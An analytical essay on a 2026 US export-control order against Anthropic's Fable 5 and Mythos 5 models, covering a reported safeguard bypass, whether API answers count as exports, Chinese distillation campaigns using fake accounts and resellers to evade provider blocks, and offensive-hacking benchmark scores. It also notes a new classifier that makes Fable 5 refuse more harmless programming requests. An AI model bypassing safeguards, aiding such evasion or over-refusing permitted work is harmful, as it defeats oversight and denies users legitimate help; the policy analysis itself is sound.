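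Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also said that an is-informed letter did not need review by other departments.

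On 12 June Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws. By 30 June it had tested other models and reported in a post that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. The post also disclosed the exploit code, which the 12 June statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said every model it tried could produce the same code.

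Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the body that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick wrote his letter. That doesn't contradict Kessler outright, because the damage could still be severe if someone defeated strong safeguards. But the government has published no evidence of its own, and on the public evidence Anthropic has the better case about how serious Amazon's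 finding was.

The day after the order, Albergotti cited a person familiar with the matter who gave another explanation, that the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune (2026), summarising that reporting, adds that the government suspected the group of using the bypass Amazon had found, but that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

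A related concern was the partners Anthropic had approved. In early June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware, citing Wired, reports that the White House soon asked Anthropic to remove the carrier and that Anthropic complied immediately. SK Telecom does very little business in China, but other companies in its parent group have large interests there. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had considered export controls over early access for organisations with links to China.

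Worry about China, unlike a safeguard flaw alone, would explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. But the claim that a Chinese group gained access rests on anonymous sources, and removing SK Telecom had not required a worldwide order.

A separate dispute makes the suspicion of retaliation reasonable, though it does not show why Lutnick acted in June. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government then declared the company a supply chain risk. A judge described the record supporting that decision as "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

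### Customers, allies and Congress

Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. The loss was worse for security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, and for companies that had just rebuilt their products around Fable 5. It also affected Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and was still evaluating both models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

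Three days after the letter, President Trump arrived in France for the G7 summit. Gizmodo reports that he refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. French President Macron discussed Europe's future access to American models with Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". A bar on foreign persons applies to allies and adversaries alike. European officials told reporters that they resented depending on decisions made in Washington.

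Members of Congress also had trouble finding out the reasons for the order. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model first, and what the company would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

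### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, a co-founder who runs the company's computing. Under the letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations in an annex, or to their foreign employees or its own. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

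This letter exempted the foreign staff of listed organisations, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation it was serving and did not have to screen users by nationality. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For the next four days, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the version made for the public.

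On 30 June a third letter lifted the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in the letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the detailed terms remain secret and that the letter set no criteria for restoring the controls.

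The controls lasted 18 days, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls the episode a freeze of roughly three weeks. The first two letters were two weeks apart, not one week as Mayer Brown reports.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. But the classifier also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming and pass them to Opus 4.8. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

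Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A finding that weaker models can reproduce would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a low score, but without an agreed scale neither developers nor officials can say in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model.

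Anthropic announced no system for checking users' nationality. The June order had distinguished between Americans and foreigners, but the new classifier treats them alike. The settlement therefore addressed the product's safety for all users, and only indirectly the stated worry about foreign military intelligence.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion makes software for lawyers and is based in San Jose, California. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who were foreign persons under the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* quotes Legion's claim that it had lost its main development tool "instantaneously". Legion argued that the field moves too fast for a company to catch up after a suspension.

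Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement during the case. It argued that the government had gone beyond ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also claimed that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials. ECRA's broad exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act was an obstacle to the claim under that act.

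The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers says that the case "was never just about Legion" but about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No judge ruled on that question, or on whether Anthropic's customers had ever received an export.

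## Whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export

An export licence requirement restricts a developer only when the developer exports something. Anthropic's foreign customers had sent prompts and received answers, while the model stayed on the provider's servers. The table compares an answer with three things that are clearly exports when a company sends them abroad.

| | Shipped chip | Copied weight file | Downloaded object code | API answer |
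|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the recipient hold afterwards? | The chip | All the weights, which with the architecture make a working model | A working program | A piece of text or code |
| Can the recipient copy it? | No, not without a chip factory | Yes, exactly and at almost no cost | Yes, unless the program has copy protection | Yes, but this doesn't copy the model |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | No | No | Rarely, and only if the program needs the supplier's approval to run | Not the answer, but the supplier can refuse the next one |
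| Does the supplier see its use? | Only by inspecting it or asking | No | Usually not | It sees the prompt and the answer, but not what the user does with the answer |

In the last column, the foreign user gets access to a capability, as Reddie puts it, rather than possession of a technology. US export law deals mainly with possession, so anyone who treats the use of a model as an export has to say what the user received. It could be the model's weights, access to the model, each separate answer, or an ability that a rival can rebuild from many answers, and each of these would justify a different control.

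### The weights

Weights fit export law best because, in Rozenshtein's words, they are "the actual technology item itself". But API users never receive them. A control on weights therefore affects only people who handle the files, such as employees and cloud partners, and anyone who steals them.

The rules on theft are clear but not very useful here. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) explains that a hacker who takes technology from a database is the one releasing it. The owner is responsible only if it conspired with the hacker or stored the technology there knowing it would be taken. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights, the service, not the developer, would have broken US export law, even if the developer's security was poor.

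Rozenshtein warns that a control covering employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. It could also eventually make it harder for American companies to hire the foreign specialists they depend on. The government can reduce these harms by licensing or exempting staff, as it did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. The larger weakness is that a control on weights does not stop a foreign hacker from typing requests into an ordinary account.

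### Access as a release

The June letter covered more than the weights. Mayer Brown reads it as treating remote use of a model as a "release", and notes that Commerce had never before named an AI model itself as the controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology has listed "models" alongside blueprints and diagrams since at least 1996, but the word there does not refer to AI models.

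A release requires an inspection or an exchange that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The bureau's draft definition of technology had mentioned information "gleaned through visual inspection". A commenter objected that what people glean depends on their ability, which an exporter cannot know, and the bureau agreed and changed "gleaned" to "revealed". Whether a release occurred therefore depends on what the exporter revealed, not on what a brilliant observer might have worked out. A Fable user saw the sentences and code the model produced, but not its weights.

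In the same document the bureau told two commenters that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from help with certain weapons and work on items involved in a violation. The bureau had taken much the same view in advisory letters to cloud companies, but this statement carries more weight because it accompanied a final rule.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the compiled version, though slowly and imperfectly. But giving the compiled program to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that if the chance of extracting source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, the chance of extracting a model's abilities through its answers shouldn't make answering a prompt one either. An API user has even less to work with than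 someone who holds the whole compiled program.

This comparison has two limits. The exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States, so e-mailing a compiled program to Toronto is an ordinary export. The exclusion also applies to software, whereas BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, and the regulations have no similar exclusion for technology that nobody can read. For a user in Toronto, however, the government has the more basic problem of showing that an item left the country, when only the answer did.

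The government could make a better case from the words "visual or other inspection". BIS said in 2016 that inspection can include hearing and touch. A rival laboratory that asks a model a million carefully chosen questions is arguably inspecting it, and the answers reveal enough to reproduce some of its capabilities. ECRA's definition of an export also begins with "includes", which leaves some room for transactions it does not list.

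Even if a court accepted this, it would cover a laboratory that queries a model on a huge scale, not a tourist who asks about restaurants. The government has also written broader definitions when it wanted to. For encryption software, BIS counts making a program available for download abroad as an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover certain "cloud-based services", under a statute that regulates transactions as well as exports. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce a power that it was already assumed to have in the June letter.

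Courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule, but the Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that they should not when a new reading unfairly surprises people who relied on an old one. The cloud industry had relied on the agency's earlier reading since 2009. Under the present rules, the better view is that ordinary use of a model releases nothing.

According to TechRadar, Legion's complaint made a different objection, that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. That is true but less damaging than the objection that no export takes place. BIS can require a licence by letter for an item that is not on the control list, but it cannot require one when nothing is exported.

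### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answer might itself be technology, which the regulations define as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. This avoids the dispute over release, because the user obviously receives the answer.

Suppose a manufacturer in Shanghai asks a model how to make a milling machine's axis more precise. A general explanation of bearings and heat expansion is in many textbooks, and published information is not subject to the EAR. But if the model works out an unpublished calibration method that takes the machine past the threshold in entry 2B001, the method could be controlled technology. Sending it to Shanghai would be an export, just as it would be if an engineer in Ohio had e-mailed it.

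Hacking is a more likely example. The control list covers technology required for developing intrusion software, which could include a model's explanation of how to exploit an unknown flaw in a bank's server. If the user wanted the explanation in order to report the flaw to the software's maker, the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure could apply. Whether an answer is controlled may therefore depend on the user's purpose.

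BIS's definition of "use" also narrows the theory. Some entries cover technology for the "use" of an item, which BIS interprets as information on all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Advice on how to run a machine is not enough under those entries, but it can be under others that list the activities separately. The regulations are less clear about an answer that combines published facts into an unpublished procedure. A developer could argue that the model added nothing secret, while officials could reply that choosing and ordering the steps is exactly the help a novice needs.

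Treating answers as technology does little to justify a ban on all foreign use. The Harvard Law Review points out that the June letter named two models but no particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help anyone make. Answers that no one has requested yet are at most potential access to technology. Rozenshtein accepts that a complete ban would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that the safeguards were too weak to block only the dangerous answers.

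The breadth of the ban is easier to judge than the safeguards, which the two sides disputed. The order covered even the more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions that had not triggered its classifiers, including the work of Legion's programmers. A ban on so much harmless use is hard to reconcile with ECRA, which directs the government to restrict items only to the extent necessary.

A control on particular answers would fit the law better. BIS could specify the technology that must not reach certain countries, and providers could filter for it. Mayer Brown thinks the June letter may have targeted the models' offensive outputs rather than AI models in general.

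Filtering would still be difficult. A specialist may need days to classify a technical document, whereas a provider would have to classify every answer within seconds, usually without knowing the user's nationality or purpose. Civil liability under the EAR does not generally depend on intent, so a company could face a penalty for an answer that none of its staff had read. A fair rule would probably judge the provider on the quality of its filters rather than on each failure. BIS's reasoning about hackers might also shift some responsibility to users. Section 734.15 covers "any act causing" a release to oneself, which could describe a user who tricks a model into giving a controlled answer.

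### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation gives the government its best reason to worry about access itself. A developer who wants to copy a skill from a stronger model, called the teacher, usually goes through four steps:

- collect many prompts that call for the skill, such as programming problems
- send them to the teacher and save its answers
- discard the bad answers, for example code that fails its tests
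- train the weaker model, called the student, to reproduce the rest

In the last step, the student reads a prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum over all the tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. If p is 0.5, the token adds about 0.69 to the loss, and if p is 0.9, it adds only about 0.11. A developer that owns both models can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens the teacher didn't choose, which teaches the student more per example. An API customer normally gets only the text.

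Distillation is common and usually harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The company objected to rivals distilling Claude, having found that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek on reasoning.

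In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Taiwan Industrial and Economic News's *Tens of Thousands of Fake Accounts Launch "Distillation Attacks"* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, and that one Alibaba operation alone involved 151 million exchanges. These counts may overlap, so they can't simply be added. The operators used stolen credit cards and bought transcripts of other people's conversations. Some secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

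That month the US NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation. The counts reflect how hard the companies tried and do not measure how much their models improved.

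If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Even 151 million exchanges would supply only about 1 per cent of that. Distillation on this scale can't replace the basic training that gives a model its general knowledge.

It can still transfer a great deal to a model that already has such knowledge. In its 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek described how it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. A model of the same size that instead practised on problems with automatic feedback solved only 47 per cent. The campaign that Anthropic reported in February collected 20 times as many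 examples as DeepSeek used.

An earlier experiment was less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. On tests of knowledge and coding, they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered closely.

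These results are compatible. Distillation works well when the answers show every step of a skill and the student model already knows most of the facts. DeepSeek had the full text of R1's reasoning, but providers often hide or summarise their models' reasoning. The usefulness of this reasoning for distillation explains why the Alibaba operation targeted Claude's reasoning as well as its final answers.

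A student model also learns mainly from the answers its teacher model gives. If Fable 5 passes a hacking request to a weaker model, the rival collects the weaker model's answer. Safeguards against direct misuse therefore make dangerous skills somewhat harder to copy, although a rival that improves its model's general programming ability will probably make it better at hacking too.

All this supports limiting bulk collection of answers by rival developers, who need millions of them. It doesn't show that a provider exports its model each time it answers a question, because the student model's weights are new numbers produced abroad and the teacher model's weights remain secret.

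### Five people

The theories give different results for people who may be using the same model in the same way. The table shows who would be involved in an export under each theory.

| Person | If only the weights are controlled | If any foreign person's access is a release | If one answer contains controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Toronto | No export | Export to Canada | Export to Canada |
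| A Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco | No export | Deemed export to Canada | Deemed export to Canada |
| An American in Munich | No export | No release, because she is not a foreign person | Export to Germany |
| A French employee in California who can open the weight files | Deemed export to France once she does | Deemed export to France | Deemed export to France |
| An American in Ohio who forwards an answer to Shanghai | No export | No release when she receives it | Export to China when she forwards it |

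An export doesn't always need a licence. Much controlled technology can go to Canada without one, so both Canadians could receive many answers that a user in Shanghai could not. The June letter removed this difference by requiring a licence for every destination.

The government also needed the word "sending" in its letter to cover users like the American in Munich. The rules on releases don't cover her, so her use is an export only if Anthropic's reply counts as sending the model to Germany. If an answer contains controlled technology, however, it is an export even though she is American, because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats any transmission out of the country as an export, whoever receives it. An exception for temporary exports lets American employers send some technology to their own staff abroad.

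Permission to open the files gives the French employee only potential access to the weights. The release happens when she sees or copies them, assuming they are technology and not object code. But BIS removed entry 4E091 in November 2026, so weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. Her employer probably doesn't need a licence now unless it has received a letter like Anthropic's.

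The American in Ohio receives her answer lawfully, because a transfer between people in the United States who are not foreign persons is not an export. When she sends controlled technology to Shanghai, she becomes the exporter. The ordinary export rules bind her, though the June letter didn't, because it was addressed to Anthropic. Anthropic could share the responsibility if it knew what she intended.

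### Speech and informational materials

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress protected in a 1988 amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That protection also limits ECRA through a cross-reference. The Treasury has long interpreted it as covering only works that already exist, so a government lawyer would reply that it doesn't cover an answer, which doesn't exist until a user asks for it. The provision also has an exception for exports controlled on national security grounds under the statute that ECRA replaced, but it is uncertain how far that exception still applies.

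Legion had a reasonable answer to the first point. The statute protects information "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and two federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, whose users constantly post new videos. But the argument is stronger for a model's answers, which people read, than for the model itself.

The First Amendment would apply regardless of what ECRA permits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, because nobody uses weights to express ideas to other people. They compare weights to object code, and the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion in Bernstein's case on whether object code is protected.

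A model's answers have a stronger claim to protection. Mark and Scher argue that a person who uses a model to write an essay is speaking with the help of a tool, so a court need not decide whether the model has rights. The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' rights as readers, including the right to receive foreign propaganda.

These rights depend on where people are, so the Canadian in San Francisco can invoke the First Amendment but the one in Toronto generally cannot. Legion, as an American company, could sue in its own right. The government could have replied that the letter left Americans free to use Fable and that Anthropic had chosen to block their access. Legion anticipated this reply in its complaint, stating that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had acted under threat of penalties. That account seems fair, at least for the first night.

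Mark and Scher think requiring a licence for API access would be an administrative prior restraint, the same kind of defect the judges found in Bernstein's case. Such a system can be constitutional if it has clear standards, quick decisions and review by a court, and if the government has to justify a refusal. The June controls were weak on at least two of these requirements. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of exempt organisations whenever he liked, and Congress has exempted export licensing from the usual form of judicial review.

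The safeguards are unnecessary if a restriction regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content. A ban on every answer applies regardless of content, so a court might apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the restriction to be substantially related to an important government interest. A ban on exploit code alone restricts far less speech, but because it depends on the answer's content, it would probably face the harder test of strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

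It could well pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government prohibit Americans from teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. Mark and Scher also cite a judge who upheld charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software, despite the engineer's argument that code is speech. A working attack on an unpatched flaw is much closer to these cases than a legal brief is. The complete ban would be vulnerable even under the easier test, which still forbids restrictions substantially broader than the government's purpose requires.

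### Can a provider enforce a control?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". Officials can track equipment by serial number, check where a buyer stores it, and visit to see how the buyer uses it. None of these methods works for an online model. A customer can open an account with an e-mail address and hide their location with a virtual private network, and an American can pass the model's answers to anyone.

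The institute is right that nationality is hard to check, but a service does have a chokepoint, which is the provider's servers. On 12 June, nobody in the world could use Fable 5 within hours of one company receiving a letter. No government could have recalled a million chips that quickly. Controlling the servers is a very effective way to shut off a model for everyone, but it works poorly for blocking only foreigners.

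A provider can also record prompts, limit how many a customer sends, refuse some subjects and close an account, none of which a shipper can do after delivery. Anthropic could count the distillation campaigns because it had records of them, which also show how well the operators hid. The 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer might send that many, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts share payment details or timing, or send similar prompts.

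Determined operators can get around that as well. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and switched automatically to another route when one blocked them. Some went through resellers that strip out information about the user. Providers can make large-scale copying slower and more expensive, but they probably can't prevent it.

Some of the access that worries Washington happens openly. Taiwan Industrial and Economic News relays a Financial Times report from July that OpenAI and Google supply advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms it links to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. OpenAI prohibits direct access from China but allows some companies with Chinese owners to use its services from approved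 countries. The two providers know who these customers are and could cut them off at once, but they continue to serve them because no rule prohibits the sales.

Reddie observes that enforcement through providers turns companies into gatekeepers who must judge the intentions of customers they profit from. Providers would also have to scan every conversation, including those of Americans, whereas customs officers inspect only a few shipments. Many conversations contain trade secrets or private matters, and some business contracts forbid the provider from storing the conversations.

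How much a provider can prevent also depends on the kind of misuse. A hacker who uses a model as an agent to break into a network may need to send it thousands of requests over several hours, and the provider can interrupt the attack partway through. But someone who wants a formula needs only one answer, which the provider cannot take back once it has arrived.

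## What should make a model a controlled item

Even if Congress declared that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, someone would still have to decide which models need a licence. Hoefer sets out two possible tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government controls a model only if it would let an adversary do materially more than they could with what is already available elsewhere. Under a capability test, the government controls any model that has a sensitive ability, even if comparable models are widely available.

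One way to write the difference is to let A be the model's score on some measure of dangerous ability, B the best score an adversary can get without it, T the score at which the ability becomes dangerous, and d the smallest improvement that matters:

capability test: control if A ≥ T

incremental-risk test: control if A ≥ T and A − B ≥ d

Written this way, the incremental-risk test can never cover more models than the capability test. It is also harder to apply, because a regulator needs to know B.

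### The best argument for each

The incremental-risk test avoids controls that impose heavy burdens but barely restrict access to a capability. If a hacker abroad can get the same help from another model, a licence requirement hurts the American developer and its allied customers, while the hacker switches to the other model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* made this argument on 12 June. The company wrote that the ability described in Amazon's report was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

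The best argument for the capability test is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. A government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. The incremental-risk test also has trouble with gradual progress. Suppose the required improvement, d, is 10 points and developers release models that score 40, 49, 58 and 67. Each is 9 points better than the one before, so the government never controls any of them, even though the last is 27 points better than the first.

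Irreversibility matters most for weights, which a developer can't get back. A provider can at least stop further use of a service, as Anthropic did in June. The argument therefore supports strict controls on weights more than on API access.

The capability test's main weakness is its breadth, since nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Models can gain such abilities without developers aiming for them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Claude Opus 5, a later general-purpose model, beat Opus 4.8 at hacking although Anthropic did not specifically train it for that. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that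 in November 2025 AISI estimated models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and that by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At that pace, a fixed threshold would soon cover most new models.

Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the capability test anyway, because it is much easier to administer. The capability test requires officials to examine only the model under review, whereas the incremental-risk test requires current knowledge of models worldwide. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, can do some of this work, but the government has not published a standard that links CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

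### Which test the statute favours

ECRA's procedure for emerging technologies, one of the two authorities Lutnick cited in June, has elements of both tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, officials from several agencies identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". They must take into account:

- the development of these technologies in foreign countries
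- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States
- how effective controls would be at limiting their spread abroad

The requirement that a technology be essential is a kind of capability threshold, but the three criteria support the incremental-risk test. A control does little to limit the spread of something foreigners already make, and a pure capability test would ignore the harm a control does to American development. Cremean (2026), in a law-journal article, likewise treats economic considerations as a limit on the power to impose controls.

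ECRA's general policy statement, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4811*, gives the capability test some support. It says controls should focus on items "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat". Together, the provisions suggest that a dangerous ability is necessary for a control but not always sufficient.

These criteria only loosely limit officials, who must consider foreign development but may still impose a control even if they find a lot of it. BIS can also act outside this procedure. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that BIS has always had authority to impose unilateral controls for national security and foreign policy reasons. Lutnick's other authority, the military-intelligence rule, depends on the risk of diversion and doesn't require him to weigh the three criteria.

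Lutnick's use of the emerging-technology procedure is questionable for another reason. The statute allows interim controls on technology that officials have identified through the interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so nobody can have had a proper chance to comment on it. He would have needed to rely on a broader category that officials had identified earlier.

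Foreign availability under the statute concerns foreign sources, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an American model, doesn't make a capability "already available" in that sense. The government could have restricted GPT-5.5 too, so Anthropic's comparison shows that a control on Anthropic alone would achieve little, but doesn't show the same for a control on both companies. By 30 June, Anthropic had better evidence from a model that the US government can't withdraw. It reported that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code.

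### What the hacking tests measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives scores for the underlying model with its safeguards off. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit a known flaw in a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The test covers 41 flaws and divides an attack into 16 automatically checked steps, from triggering the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Mythos 5 completed the last step for more than half of the flaws.

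The other three tests in the table require a model to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, crash open-source programs without hints about where the flaws are, and reproduce known flaws from a description.

| Model | ExploitBench: steps completed | Firefox: working exploits | Open-source programs: crashed | Known flaws: reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 78% | 88.4% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
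| Mythos Preview (April) | 69% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 83.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 8.8% | 61.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | not given | not given | not given |

Whether a model passes the incremental-risk test could depend on which benchmark is used. Mythos 5 scores almost 80 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox benchmark, but less than 6 points higher on reproducing known flaws. The second gap may be small because that benchmark is nearly saturated, leaving the best models little room to improve.

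Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen tests of hacking ability. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting known flaws. It was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones, because earlier models were already good at that.

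Results also depend on which version of a model the testers get. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos. Anthropic had expected its lead to last six to 18 months, but it seemed to have vanished in weeks. However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. The stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as did Mythos 5. An official applying the incremental-risk test would have found almost no gap in early May and a large one a month later.

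### From scores to harm

A high score may overstate how often the model would succeed against real targets. The Firefox test left out the sandbox, a barrier that normally confines an attacker who has broken into part of the browser. AISI's simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Mythos 5 failed to complete a similar simulation that had basic defences and another that imitated an industrial control system. AISI judged it capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it was inside.

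Scores can also be too low. AISI thought the models would probably do better if they could process more text per attempt. A skilled criminal would add expertise that an automated test doesn't supply.

Evidence from actual use is still hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May, as Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the work, so a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Flaw counts also measure a benefit, since defenders can fix the flaws they find. They don't measure how many attacks a public release would have caused.

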